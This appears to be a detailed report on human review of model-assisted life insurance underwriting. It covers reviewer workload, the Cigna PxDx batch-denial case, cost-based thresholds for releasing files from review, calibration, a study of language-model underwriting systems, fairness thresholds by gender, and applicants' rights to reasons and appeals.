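The number of applications in the US market probably won't triple soon. Randall (2026), in *What's driving individual life insurance growth in the US?*, cites the industry research group LIMRA, which put new individual premium at $4.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 3 percent. Premium isn't the same as applications, but applications growing by 3 percent a year would take about 37 years to triple. A single insurer can grow much faster by buying a competitor or opening an online sales channel. Even at 3 percent a year, if nobody adds staff, a 30-minute review shrinks to 26 minutes after five years and 22 after ten.

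Underwriters can also run short of time even when the number of applications stays the same, because each file contains more to review. Ghalili describes "a growing volume of data" as electronic health records spread (InsuranceNewsNet's *Strong underwriting*), and RGA also mentions genetic tests and years of fitness tracker readings. Models then produce further outputs from the data. Between them, RGA and Craven and colleagues describe a medical summary, a fraud score, a recommended risk class with a rationale, an analysis of which evidence influenced the result, and an automated review of the finished case.

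If an underwriter spends one minute on the output of each of five tools, every file takes five minutes longer. Over 100,000 files, that adds more than 8,000 hours, the work of five or six people. At the insurer whose volume has tripled, those five minutes are half of the 10 available for each file. False alarms add another 2,500 hours if each tool wrongly flags 3 percent of the 100,000 files and each flag takes 10 minutes to clear.

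Some outputs are worth the time it takes to read them. A tool that points out a contradiction between the prescription history and the doctor's notes, for example, saves the underwriter from making that comparison herself. Others mainly give her another number to reconcile with the rest. Poon-Affat advises insurers to start with the underwriting problem and the workflow, not the technology. That would at least make them ask what an underwriter should stop doing when a new score appears on her screen.

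The third demand on underwriters' time is testing, documenting and correcting the models. Deloitte's *EMEA Model Risk Management Survey* (2025) covered 49 insurers in Europe and South Africa. Small insurers had an average of 18 models, medium-sized ones 108 and large ones 188, and the largest inventory held almost 500. Companies define "model" differently, and these counts include models for everything from capital requirements to marketing, so underwriters would be involved with only a fraction of them.

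Reviewing even a fraction of files takes time. Suppose ten models affect underwriting, and each needs 300 hours a year from underwriters who prepare test files, investigate disagreements and update guidelines. That is 3,000 hours a year, or two full-time people. The work doesn't increase with the number of applications, so a large insurer can absorb it more easily than a small one. But it requires the most experienced underwriters, who also handle the hardest files.

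Deloitte's other results suggest that many insurers have not yet provided for this work. In the survey, 57 percent used AI or machine learning, but only 15 percent considered their controls fully adequate for it, and a shortage of skills was among the main difficulties. Sixty-three percent had clearly defined the role of model owner, the person accountable for a model's quality, down from 74 percent in 2023. The drop may only reflect a different sample, because the 2023 survey had 34 participants. Without a model owner, an underwriter who notices that summaries keep omitting kidney results has no accountable person to report the problem to.

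### The Cigna case

The best-documented example of review with almost no time per case comes from health insurance. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system at the US insurer Cigna called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna listed the diagnoses for which it considered certain tests and treatments necessary. Software marked claims that didn't match the list for denial, and company doctors signed the denials in batches. Internal documents showed that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that signing a batch of 50 took about 10 seconds.

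At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. At 10 minutes each, they would have taken 50,000.

The high cost of proper review had protected patients. Former executives told ProPublica that processing an individual denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna paid many small claims. Batch signing removed that cost. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it estimated that it would refuse more than 17,800 additional claims a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per refusal, too little to justify having a doctor read each file.

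Cigna disputes this account and told the reporters it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a later statement, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple code-matching software that speeds up payment, not AI or an algorithm. Cigna also says the process covers only about 50 low-cost procedures and automatically pays 94 percent of the claims it checks. The process takes place after treatment, and a doctor's office can resubmit a refused claim with a different code. The 94 percent is consistent with the reporters' figure of 300,000 refusals, which would have come from about 5 million claims if the same share applied in 2022.

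Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their health plans said that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had complied because its doctors used the software. The judge rejected that reading in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He reasoned that an algorithm's output does not become a medical director's decision just because the director "pushes the button", and he let the claim that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members go ahead. At this stage a court takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so the ruling did not establish what Cigna's doctors did. The judge dismissed the patients' claims for the unpaid benefits. He also found that PxDx had not processed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, who therefore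 could not challenge its use.

Two named plaintiffs remained by August 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the parties were sharing witnesses with a similar lawsuit in Connecticut. They proposed 29 October 2026 as the deadline for the plaintiffs to ask the court to let them represent a wider class of patients. The trial date is 30 November 2027.

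Unlike a health insurer, which saves money when it wrongly refuses a claim, a life insurer loses a sale when it wrongly declines an applicant. Its most expensive mistakes are approvals, so it has financial reasons to review approvals properly. The state laws that require a doctor to review health claims have no general counterpart for life insurance applicants. Applicants also have no policy yet, so they can't point to a promise in a contract as Cigna's members did. A life insurer that publicly says an underwriter reviews every decision might still have to defend what it means by "reviews".

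Batch signing would work the same way in life insurance. If the system lets an underwriter accept 50 proposals with one click, she will be tempted to do it as volume rises, and an insurer can prevent this by requiring her to open each file. The figures in the reporting came from Cigna's own spreadsheets. A life insurer would have records to draw on too, since its workflow software would normally store when an underwriter opened and closed each case.

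Cigna doctors also reviewed individual requests to approve treatment in advance, which more closely resembles underwriting. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that a nurse first prepared each file and often recommended a denial, with wording that the doctor could paste into the decision. The company's monthly dashboard listed a "handle time" of four minutes for such a request. At that pace, the insurer with 100,000 applications would need fewer than five underwriters.

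Debby Day, one of the doctors, took longer. In one file, the nurse had entered a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. In another, the nurse recommended refusing a neck scan when the injury was to the hip. Both recommendations would have looked reasonable to someone who didn't open the records. Day's managers put her on a plan to raise her productivity score and warned that she could lose her job. The reporters found they could reproduce most doctors' scores by multiplying the number of cases by the allotted times and dividing by the hours worked.

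Cigna called Day a disgruntled former employee. It said that the four minutes were an average, not a limit, that it used the dashboard mainly to plan staffing, and that it expected thorough and independent reviews. But two other former medical directors agreed with Day that the dashboard encouraged doctors to value speed. Day said she had asked her superiors how often patients' appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, but nobody would tell her. Without that number, the dashboard showed only that her careful reviews were slow.

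## Setting the thresholds that release cases from review

An insurer with more files than its underwriters can properly read can either shorten every review or release some files without review and spend more time on the rest. If 100,000 files take 30 minutes each and the insurer releases 40,000 of them, the same staff can spend 50 minutes on each remaining file. The insurer then has to choose the threshold at which a case goes to an underwriter. Thresholds used to guide underwriters, but with predictive models they "govern how and when machines are allowed to act", according to Gen Re's *AI in Life & Health Underwriting*, published in August 2026.

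### From parallel running to release

Insurers usually begin with past applications. Quah and Cox (2017), in *Integrated Analytics*, describe how the reinsurer Munich Re built a model from two years of applications for which it had both the data and the underwriters' final decisions. It trained the model on 70 percent of the applications and tested it on the rest. The model used about 100 facts, such as age, marital status and the reason for any weight loss, but no exam, fluid test or doctor's statement. It chose the best class for about 90 percent of the applicants underwriters had put in that class. That figure doesn't count the applicants the model wrongly put in the best class, which is the more expensive mistake.

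An insurer can't use old files to test how a model performs on a new application form, or on applicants who have learned that nobody will check their weight. The next step is to run the model on live applications while underwriters decide them as before. Underwriters should not see the model's proposed decisions, so an insurer that already reviews every decision with the proposal on the screen has to hide it for a sample of files.

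The insurer measures how often the model and the underwriters agree, separately for each group of similar files. It counts proposals more generous than the underwriter's decision separately from harsher ones. Underwriters often disagree with each other, so a disagreement with the model isn't necessarily the model's error. A second underwriter who doesn't know which answer came from the model can settle the disagreement.

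If the results are good, the insurer releases a narrow band, for instance non-smokers under 40 with no diagnosed illness who are applying for no more than $250,000 of coverage. Even for a band this narrow, it needs about 300 randomly chosen files with no errors to be 95 percent confident that no more than 1 percent of proposals are wrong. If the true error rate is 0.5 percent, nearly four out of five such samples will contain at least one error, so the insurer will probably have to check many more files.

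US insurers widened their programs for skipping the medical exam in much the same way. Most of these programs started in 2017 and 2018 with a limited number of cases and grew slowly, according to *Mortality Slippage Study and Monitoring Best Practices* (2024), published by the Society of Actuaries. Insurers could not use death claims to guide the expansion, because the policies went mostly to younger and healthier people, few of whom had died. Early programs accepted only the better non-smoking classes, according to *Accelerated Underwriting Analysis* (2023), by Pickett and Kachelmuss of the reinsurer RGA. Insurers later added standard classes and smokers. Some now accept people with above-average risk but put them in broad groups, because the insurers lack the medical detail to set a precise surcharge.

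After releasing a band, the insurer has to keep sending a random share of the band's files to underwriters so that it can still compare the model's decisions with theirs. It should also decide in advance what would make it return the band to full review, such as too many errors in a quarter's sample, a change in its guidelines or a new version of the language model. Reviewing those 40,000 released files again would take 20,000 hours a year, or about 13 underwriters, and an insurer that has let them go can't rehire them within a week.

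### The usual limits

Most published limits on age and sum insured determine who can skip the medical exam, and many of those applicants still get a human review. Munich Re's *2024 AUW Survey Results* covers 27 US companies. Their programs had an average maximum sum insured of $2.5 million, but on average only 11 percent of business was accelerated without an underwriter. The companies expected to underwrite 49 percent of their life business without an underwriter by 2030. Those that predicted less cited the work of adding new data sources, getting security approvals and redesigning applications.

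Insurers often combine limits on age and sum insured. A third of the programs in Munich Re's survey reserved their highest sums for younger applicants, usually by lowering the maximum from age 50. Pickett and Kachelmuss found that 60 was the most common age limit for skipping the medical exam. Some programs also require a digital health record for the largest sums.

Releasing applicants from review because they are young is riskier than it seems. In RGA's data, faster underwriting added the most mortality among people aged 40 and over, but it added more among those aged 18 to 30 than among those in their thirties. Pickett and Kachelmuss suggest that people in their twenties see doctors less often, so an illness is less likely to appear in their records. An insurer that releases young applicants with empty files may therefore miss some who are ill.

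Limits set by medical condition work best for illnesses whose effect on mortality is well understood and whose guidelines are stable. Gen Re recommends referring cases with greater uncertainty, a large potential impact or changing standards. An insurer might therefore release an applicant with well-controlled high blood pressure from review, but refer her if she also has kidney disease.

A model can also predict which applicants are likely to have given false answers. Munich Re's *Predictive Analytics and BMI Misrepresentation* describes a model for identifying applicants who understate their body mass index, or weight relative to height, by at least 6 percent. Such understatement raised expected mortality by 2.2 percent when everyone was accepted without an exam. Sending the riskiest fifth of applicants to an exam cut the increase to 1.4 percent, and the other four-fifths could still be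 accepted without one. A simple rule based on reported weight would not have identified the applicants who understated, because they were about equally common at every reported level.

Finally, insurers set thresholds for the model's confidence. Quah and Cox describe a model that gives each applicant four probabilities. Three are for the good classes, and the fourth is for a group that needs an underwriter, which consists of smokers, people with above-average risk and people the insurer would decline. The table shows their five examples.

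| Result of full underwriting | Best class | Second-best class | Standard class | Needs an underwriter | Result of the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best class | 94% | 5% | 1% | 0% | Best class |
| Declined | 2% | 44% | 30% | 24% | Referred |
| Second-best class | 8% | 73% | 14% | 5% | Second-best class |
| Declined | 70% | 12% | 11% | 7% | Best class |
| Standard class | 55% | 8% | 35% | 2% | Standard class |

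The fourth applicant would have received the insurer's best price although full underwriting had declined him. The model gave him a 70 percent chance of belonging in the best class, which was enough for approval without review, but also a 7 percent chance of belonging in the group that needs an underwriter. A rule that referred anyone with more than a 5 percent chance of being in that group would have sent him to an underwriter and still released the other three approvals from review. It is usually better to set the limit on the probability of a costly error than on the probability of the most likely class.

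Munich Re tested many combinations of thresholds and chose the one that automated the most cases while keeping extra mortality within a target range. This method controls the total cost of errors, but it doesn't show whether reviewing any particular group of files would have been worth the cost.

### When a review pays for itself

Let *p* be the chance that the model's proposal is wrong, *r* the catch rate and *L* the loss from an uncorrected error over the life of the policy. Let *c* now stand for the cost of one review. Reviewing a file prevents an average loss of *p* × *r* × *L*, so it pays when

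*p × r × L > c*, which is the same as *p > c / (r × L)*.

If a review costs $50, an average error costs $5,000 and the underwriter catches 80 percent of errors, review is worth its cost for files on which the model has more than a 1.25 percent chance of being wrong. If the catch rate falls to 40 percent, the cut-off rises to 2.5 percent. An insurer that applied this calculation mechanically would respond to careless reviews by releasing more files from review, when it might do better to improve the reviews.

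The loss varies enormously between errors. *Measuring Mortality Slippage in Accelerated Underwriting* (Hu and Kocisak, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a 35-year-old man who applies for a 20-year, $250,000 policy. A fast process puts him in the top class, when full underwriting would have put him in the standard one. The assumed effect is to add $69 to the present value of expected claims. At the other extreme, the applicant in the earlier illustration, whom the insurer should have declined, adds $5,000 a year, or $100,000 over 20 years before interest and cancellations. The table keeps the review cost at $50 and the catch rate at 80 percent.

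| Error | Loss to the insurer | Review pays if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Top class instead of standard, as in Hu and Kocisak's example | $69 | 91% |
| Average error assumed above | $5,000 | 1.25% |
| Approval of someone the insurer should have declined | $100,000 | 0.06% |

Suppose that 3 percent of the proposals in a band contain the small error and 0.1 percent contain the large one. Review costs $50 per file and saves, on average, less than $2 per file by catching the small errors and $80 by catching the large ones. It is worth doing almost entirely because of the large errors, which affect one applicant in a thousand. An insurer that looked only at how often underwriters changed the class would probably misjudge this band, because nearly all the changes would correct small errors.

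Reviewers also wrongly change a share *w* of the correct proposals. Let *M* be the loss each time, for example the profit on a policy when a healthy applicant gets a worse price and buys elsewhere. The cut-off then becomes

*p > (c + w × M) / (r × L + w × M)*.

With *w* at 2 percent and *M* at $1,000, the cut-off rises from 1.25 to about 1.7 percent, or from 2.5 to about 3.5 percent for the less careful team.

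The cost of a review includes the underwriter's pay and any business lost to the delay. If the delay makes one applicant in 50 give up on a policy worth $1,000 to the insurer, that adds $20 per file. If the insurer can't hire more underwriters, the cost of reviewing an easy file is the loss the underwriter would have prevented by spending that time on a harder one. If that loss is $200, the basic cut-off becomes 5 percent, regardless of the underwriter's salary.

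An insurer can add a short check between full review and no review. McKinsey's *The future underwriting operating system*, written about commercial insurance, proposes three lanes, and in the middle one software prepares the case for quick human approval. Suppose a short check costs $15 and catches half of the errors, while the full review still costs $50 and catches 80 percent. If each missed error costs $5,000, the insurer should release files with less than a 0.6 percent chance of error, give a full review to those above about 2.3 percent, and give the short check to those in between.

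The catch rate also depends on the evidence that a referral brings in. *The Danger of Keeping it Too Simple with Digital Underwriting Evidence* (Hu, Pickett and Waas, 2025) reports on 156 applications that two insurers' accelerated programs had accepted. When RGA had them reassessed with electronic health records, 13 (8 percent) became declines, though with so few cases the true share could be about 5 to 14 percent. The 8 percent rate is far above any cut-off calculated here for an error this serious. But an underwriter who reread the original files would have caught few of these applicants, because the evidence against them was in records she didn't have. For such cases, an insurer gains more by buying the records than by adding a reviewer.

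### Checking the model's estimate of its own errors

The formula works only if *p* is calibrated, meaning that about 1 percent of the files given a 1 percent chance of error turn out to be wrong. Suppose the real figure is 3 percent. The insurer will release these files because 1 percent is below the cut-off, although reviewing each one would have prevented an average of $120 of losses for $50. Over 10,000 files, it loses $700,000. The insurer can detect the problem by grouping files by the model's estimate and comparing the proposals in each group with decisions that underwriters made without seeing them.

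Some confidence scores are not probabilities. *Governing the Edge* (2026) describes a system for commercial insurance that adds three components, each scored from 0 to 1, with weights of 0.40 for intra-agent, 0.35 for inter-agent and 0.25 for governance. The system refers a case to a person when the total is below 0.80. A case with full marks on the first two components reaches 0.80 with only 0.2 on governance. The score may still rank cases usefully, but 0.80 doesn't mean a 20 percent chance of error, and a test on 20 invented scenarios is too small to establish the actual error rate at that score.

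Outdated training data can lead a model to assign high confidence to wrong decisions. After the change in diabetes guidelines that Gen Re describes in Asian markets, a model trained on older files might give a 95 percent probability that someone with well-controlled diabetes needs a surcharge. That estimate could be perfectly calibrated to underwriters' past decisions, and a test on files from the same period would confirm the calibration.

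Besides giving recent decisions more weight, Gen Re suggests separating the files by the version of the guidelines underwriters were using, or restricting what the model learns about particular illnesses. The insurer can also tighten the threshold by referring everyone with diabetes until underwriters have decided enough cases under the new guidelines to test the model again. This matters even more when guidelines become stricter, because the old model would then approve people too generously, and nobody would check any approvals the insurer had released from review.

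A model can be well calibrated overall and still unreliable for a small group. Gen Re warns that models built for overall accuracy may do worse on rare outcomes and on minorities. An insurer should therefore check its error estimates separately for groups such as older applicants or people with a given illness, where it has enough files to do so.

### When a language model should refer

A language model can produce a convincing answer even when the file doesn't contain the fact it needs. In July 2026, Richardson, Meyers and colleagues tested this on small-business insurance in *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting*. They used a language model to write a 143-page underwriting guide and created 635 applications, which human reviewers checked. In one example, the guide allowed grocery sales only on less than 5,000 square feet. A shop used half of its 12,000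 square feet for groceries, so the system had to calculate 6,000 and reject the application. In a fifth of the applications, neither the form nor outside data contained the decisive fact, and the right answer was to refer the case to a person.

Richardson and colleagues compared three systems. The first gave the application to a language model in a single step, and the second also retrieved passages from the guide. In the third, one part decided the clear cases, another searched for missing facts, and another checked rules that required several facts.

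| Share of correct decisions with GPT-5.2 | Single step | With retrieval | Divided work |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applications | 77.6% | 76.9% | 86.5% |
| Sound applications that the system should accept | 96.9% | 95.3% | 100.0% |
| Applications with a decisive fact missing | 56.7% | 53.5% | 84.3% |

The single-step system accepted or rejected 55 of the 127 applications that lacked a decisive fact. Dividing the work reduced that number to 20. The divided system still accepted every sound application, so the drop did not come from referring everything. The design mattered more than the model. With the much smaller GPT-4o mini, the divided system got 85.1 percent of all decisions right, more than GPT-5.2 achieved in a single step.

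These were invented businesses, and newer models may do better. But the remaining errors are common enough to matter when setting a threshold. If 5 percent of an insurer's files lacked a decisive fact and its system decided 16 percent of those anyway, 0.8 percent of all files would be decided without that fact.

Life insurers can use fixed rules, instead of the language model, for part of this judgment. A rule could refer anyone treated for high blood pressure if the summary shows no kidney result from the past two years. This would also catch the missing kidney result in the earlier example, because the rule would apply whatever the reason for the gap.

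Richardson and colleagues stress that no single boundary between accepting, rejecting and referring is best for every insurer. The best boundary depends on how serious wrong acceptance, wrong rejection, unnecessary review and delay are relative to one another, and these don't all affect the same people.

### Models that can approve but not decline

Many insurers let a model approve applicants but leave refusals to an underwriter. Manulife does this, and the model that Quah and Cox describe can only assign one of three good classes or refer the case. But Munich Re's definition of accelerated underwriting also includes programs that automatically decline anyone who doesn't meet the requirements, with no fallback to traditional underwriting.

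The usual argument for the approve-only design is that the model can't harm applicants, who get either a fast approval or the same human assessment they would have had without it. An insurer that counted only its own losses, however, would review approvals first and let software issue many of the declines. A wrong approval can cost it $100,000, while a wrong decline costs it only the profit on one policy. If that profit is $500, reviewing a proposed decline pays only when the model has more than a 12.5 percent chance of being wrong.

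The result changes if the insurer counts the applicant's loss. Suppose a wrong decline costs her $10,000, because she pays more elsewhere or her family goes without cover. The total loss is then $10,500, and review is worth its cost when the chance of error is above 0.6 percent. No accounting rule requires an insurer to include that $10,000. The legal duties described earlier partly have the same effect, since an automated refusal can oblige the insurer to explain the decision and provide a human review afterwards.

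Reviewing every proposed refusal also makes practical sense. Refusals are fairly rare, so reviewing them is cheap. If a model proposes to decline 5 percent of applicants and each review costs $50, the cost averages $2.50 across all applications. An underwriter can also ask for another test or find a way to offer cover, and some of those cases become sales. These seem better reasons for the design than the claim that approvals are harmless.

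An approval can still harm an applicant if it comes at a worse price than the applicant deserves. According to the model, the fifth person in Munich Re's table most likely belonged in the best class, but the thresholds put him in the standard one, which happened to be correct. If it had been wrong, he would have overpaid for years, and no underwriter would have seen the case. An insurer that wants to protect applicants should release an approval from review only if it gives them the class they asked for or the best one available.

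Referral can also disadvantage an applicant. In *Danger in Predictive Models for Underwriting*, Davis (2013) considered an insurer that claims its model can only help people because it is used only to decide who must supply more information. He called this claim "debatable" and suggested testing whether one group ends up being charged more than another. According to JD Supra, New York's insurance regulator issued a circular letter in 2019 that counted an applicant's inability to use an accelerated process as an adverse underwriting decision, which gives the applicant a right to specific reasons. The law firm Carlton Fields disputed the legal basis in *NY DFS Delivers an Icy Blast to Insurers Using External Data Sources*, arguing that the statute is about premiums and rates, not the choice of underwriting process. Locke Lord (2024) reported that the regulator clarified the letter in another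 one in 2024.

The insurer doesn't always bear the whole cost of a wrong approval. If a reinsurer pays half of each claim, a $5,000 error costs the insurer $2,500, and the insurer's cut-off for releasing cases from review doubles from 1.25 to 2.5 percent. The reinsurer has a reason to object to the higher cut-off. Customers may also bear some of the cost. In Gen Re's 2025 survey, about four-fifths of the companies that answered included the extra mortality from accelerated underwriting in their prices, so healthy and truthful applicants help pay for the model's mistakes. At the other companies, the loss reduces profits unless they have offset it elsewhere.

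### A threshold for each gender

An insurer that sets one threshold for everyone may still treat groups unequally. The reinsurer Swiss Re and the consulting firm Accenture studied such a case for the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which published the results in February 2022. Swiss Re's *A journey into Responsible AI* describes the exercise, which used synthetic data. In it, a hypothetical insurer used a model to choose which existing customers to offer life insurance with simplified underwriting.

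The insurer tested the model for false negatives, which were customers who qualified for simplified underwriting but did not get the offer. To pass, the model's false negative rate could differ by no more than 20 percent between groups. For example, a model that missed 10 percent of qualifying women and 15 percent of qualifying men would fail, because the men's rate would be 50 percent higher than the women's.

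The 20 percent came from the four-fifths rule, which US authorities use to look for discrimination in hiring. That rule compares the shares of people selected, not the shares missed. In the same example, the model selects 90 percent of qualifying women and 85 percent of qualifying men, a difference of about 6 percent, so it would pass. Whether an insurer has to change its thresholds can therefore depend on which of two reasonable measures is used.

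The model passed the fairness test for ethnicity but failed it for gender, because it disadvantaged men compared with women of similar risk. After weighing the gain in fairness against the loss in performance, the insurer kept the model unchanged and adopted a separate threshold for each gender, which brought the difference within the limit.

That loss could be substantial in a real program. Pickett and Kachelmuss found that the extra mortality from accelerated underwriting was 40 percent above the program average for men and 40 percent below it for women. If the same pattern held, a more lenient threshold for men would correct the inequality in who misses out on the faster route, but it would also add wrong approvals among men, where they already cost the most. Gen Re says that different definitions of fairness can lead to different outcomes, and that an insurer has to choose one and document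 it.

Separate thresholds may also be illegal. PartnerRe, another reinsurer, distinguishes technical bias, in which a model works differently for different groups, from unlawful discrimination, which includes using a protected characteristic directly in an underwriting decision. The Singapore remedy corrects technical bias but could itself be unlawful discrimination.

Gender-specific thresholds carry the greatest legal risk in the EU. In its 2011 Test-Achats judgment, the Court of Justice struck down the exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums. Since December 2012, insurers have had to give new customers the same premiums and benefits regardless of sex. Gender-specific thresholds could send a woman and a man with the same score down different routes because of their sex. If one route led to a better price or easier acceptance, the insurer would probably be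 breaking EU law. The synthetic insurer's good intentions would not obviously help, because it would still treat individual women less favorably.

US law is less uniform. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *A Practical Guide to Navigating Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2024) notes that several states ban the use of gender in setting car insurance rates even where the data show a real difference. In life insurance, Davis wrote that the law prohibits the use of race and, "in some cases, sex". Many states let life insurers charge women less because women live longer. But a threshold meant to equalize error rates has a different purpose, so an insurer would need legal advice in each state before using such a threshold.

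An insurer that can't use separate thresholds can look for the inputs that make the model underrate healthy men and replace them with better evidence. It can also make the threshold more lenient for everyone, so that the model misses fewer healthy men but wrongly approves more customers, or send customers just below the threshold to an underwriter.

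## Appeals and reconsideration

When an insurer stops having underwriters review declines, the applicant has to notice any mistake herself and persuade the insurer to look again, which insurers call reconsideration. Applicants can also ask for reconsideration after an underwriter has reviewed the decision, but it then serves a different purpose.

Suppose the 45-year-old with high blood pressure lives in Minnesota. Her prescription history includes a diabetes drug that a pharmacy sold to someone with a similar name. The model classifies her as a diabetic who hid her illness, and the insurer declines her.

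### The notice and its reasons

Minnesota Statutes' *Reasons for Adverse Underwriting Decisions* requires the insurer or agent to give the applicant the specific reasons in writing. The notice must also either include the personal information that supports those reasons or tell her that she can ask for it and for its sources. If someone else's diabetes prescription is in her file and the notice mentions only her "prescription history", she may assume that the insurer objected to her blood pressure tablets. A notice that names the diabetes drug would let her see that the record isn't hers.

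In some other states, an applicant might have to ask even for the reasons for an adverse decision. Illinois's *Reasons for Adverse Underwriting Decisions* lets an insurer wait for a written request before giving reasons, and the applicant has 90 business days to make one. Connecticut gives the insurer 21 business days to answer such a request, according to the statute's text on FindLaw. In a 2022 Gen Re survey of accelerated programs, only about a third of companies reported giving clients a specific reason.

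New York's circular letter on AI and outside data goes further. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), the applicant can also ask for the specific data behind the result, and the state's regulator may treat inadequate disclosure as an unfair trade practice.

Even a complete notice gives only the facts about the applicant and leaves out the statistics that link them to a price. An applicant can prove that she doesn't have diabetes, but if she does have it, she can hardly show without those statistics that the insurer's surcharge is too high. A consumer committee of the Law Council of Australia proposed requiring insurers to produce, on request, the actuarial or statistical data they rely on to justify an exclusion from cover.

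### Correcting a supplier's record

The insurer usually can't correct the prescription history, because it belongs to the company that sold it. In the US, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) governs such consumer reports as well as credit histories. If a report contributed to an adverse decision, the applicant can get a free copy and dispute its contents. The supplier then has 30 days to reinvestigate and correct or delete what is wrong, as the data company Verisk explains for its driving records.

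Applicants can similarly dispute their records at MIB, the industry's data exchange, which holds information on medical conditions and dangerous hobbies. Anyone with a file there can get a free copy every 12 months, according to CFPB's *MIB, Inc*. People can dispute an entry without a copy, though MIB advises that having one makes it easier to specify the error. Quility, which supports insurance agents, warns them that obtaining the file can take a few weeks and the dispute up to 45 days. An accelerated program might decline an applicant within days, but she could wait more than three months for a corrected record if she also had to wait 21 business days for the insurer's reasons.

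It is hard to tell how often such errors occur. MIB reports that only 1 to 2 percent of its consumer files have needed changes, but this figure can't include errors that nobody noticed. *Declined by a machine?* (Salangsang, 2026), a guide for agents, warns without giving figures that miscoded drugs, outdated records and information from other people's files are more common than the industry likes to admit.

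Correcting the record does not by itself change the decision. One company told the states in the 2023 survey that applicants may ask for a new review once the data supplier has made the correction. A supplier that also answered the survey sends the insurer the corrected report and asks it to reconsider on the applicant's behalf. An insurer could require all its suppliers to do this, so that fewer applicants give up halfway.

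### Asking the insurer to look again

An applicant can contest a decision because the data are wrong, because she has new medical evidence, or because she thinks the insurer misjudged the evidence it had. Her agent often starts with an informal call or letter. The agent may know, for instance, that a doctor prescribed an antidepressant for migraines, a reason the pharmacy record wouldn't show. Salangsang also suggests moving the case from accelerated to full underwriting. If that fails, the agent can try another insurer whose model weighs the same data differently.

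A request for reconsideration typically goes to the original underwriter or a more senior colleague. Difficult medical questions go to the medical director, a doctor who advises underwriters on what a diagnosis or test result means for mortality.

Not every insurer will reconsider on all three grounds. Quility tells agents that SBLI cannot reconsider an application unless MIB has corrected an error in its report. A rule like this helps an applicant whose file lists a drug prescribed to someone else, but not one whose accurate records the insurer misread. The second applicant has no new evidence to send because the proof is already in her file.

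Australia's Life Insurance Code of Practice commits insurers to explaining their underwriting decisions and letting customers have them reviewed, according to the industry association CALI (2024). In November 2023, an insurer reported that its standard letter did not tell declined applicants how to send more information, seek a review or complain. The replacement letter described the assessment as "final at this time", Insurance News reported. It also wrongly told people that they could have the decision reviewed only if they provided new information, according to the Life Code Compliance Committee's *Insurer sanctioned for failing to inform customers of review rights* (2025).

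The breach affected 170 customers. The insurer's governance process had checked and approved the faulty letter, and the insurer at first wanted to rely on financial advisers to contact the people affected. The committee ordered an audit of the insurer's decision letters and telephone scripts. If the insurer had been counting appeals, it might have taken a low number caused by its letter as a sign that applicants were satisfied.

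Australia's rules may become stricter. An independent reviewer's interim report in April 2026 suggested that insurers would have to raise their standards in areas including underwriting and complaints, according to Mallesons' *Interim Report of the Life Insurance Code of Practice Review* (2026). CALI received the final report on 30 June and planned to publish the industry's response by the end of September (CALI's *Stronger protections for Australians*).

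### Complaining to an outside body

An applicant who can't resolve a complaint with the insurer can take it to an outside body. In the US this is usually the state's insurance department, which mainly checks whether the insurer followed the law. In the UK it is the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can examine how an insurer treated an individual. In one case, a man complained that the insurer Vitality had offered him cover and then refused it after he accepted. The service's investigator found that Vitality was entitled to refuse but had taken too long to give him correct guidance and a decision. Vitality had already paid him £150 and sent a food hamper, and the investigator recommended another £100.

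The man wanted the cover, so this was of little use to him. An outside body may find it easier to judge whether an insurer was slow or misleading than whether it put someone in the right risk class, because insurers legitimately differ on risk classes. For most applicants, asking the insurer to reconsider is therefore probably the best chance of changing the underwriting decision.

### The 2023 survey on contested decisions

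In the 2023 survey, the NAIC asked the 94 companies that were using, planning or exploring AI how applicants could contest the companies' decisions. Many reported having a process but no record of how often people used it. The totals differ because not every company answered every question.

| Question about life underwriting | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company have a process for contesting an adverse decision? | 74 | 20 |
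| Does it log the number of contested decisions? | 38 | 56 |
| Does it tell consumers about data outside the FCRA? | 38 | 55 |
| Can consumers correct such data? | 37 | 43 |

At least 36 companies had a process for contesting decisions but kept no log of objections. They could not have told a regulator how many applicants objected or how many of those were right. Even a log may miss an agent's phone call asking for reconsideration, unless underwriters also record informal requests.

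The answers about data outside the FCRA may be less troubling than they look. Some companies don't use such data in underwriting, so a "no" from them harms nobody. Others said they limit its use, and one takes no adverse action because of it. Another uses it only to choose which FCRA reports to order. That choice can still affect which evidence the insurer sees, and a declined applicant who is given the reasons would learn only about the report the insurer received.

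When the states asked about appeal and recourse, many companies described privacy notices and consent forms in their written answers. These documents tell an applicant at the outset what kinds of data the insurer may collect, but they are of limited use to her once the insurer has declined her. More useful answers described notices that give the specific evidence, its source and instructions for appealing. At one company, underwriters note when they base a decision on a tool such as an outside risk score, and the company sends an FCRA letter to every applicant for whom they used that score as a basis. NAIC found that correcting data could be as simple as using an app or could require personal contact with the agent or company. It also found that some consumers may not know that an insurer is using their data.

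### A second human look, or the first

When a person reviews every decision, an appeal is a second human review. The first underwriter has read the file and, ideally, recorded why she accepted the proposal, so a colleague can check both the evidence and her reasoning. The danger is that the appeal goes back to the first underwriter, who would have to admit her own mistake.

If software declined the applicant, the appeal may be the first time a person considers her case. Where the law entitles applicants to human intervention after an automated decision, the insurer may also use the appeal to provide it. When no one has reviewed the case before, the appeal reviewer has to underwrite it from the beginning, which takes longer than checking a colleague's work. An insurer that staffs its appeals desk only for quick checks will have too few reviewers.

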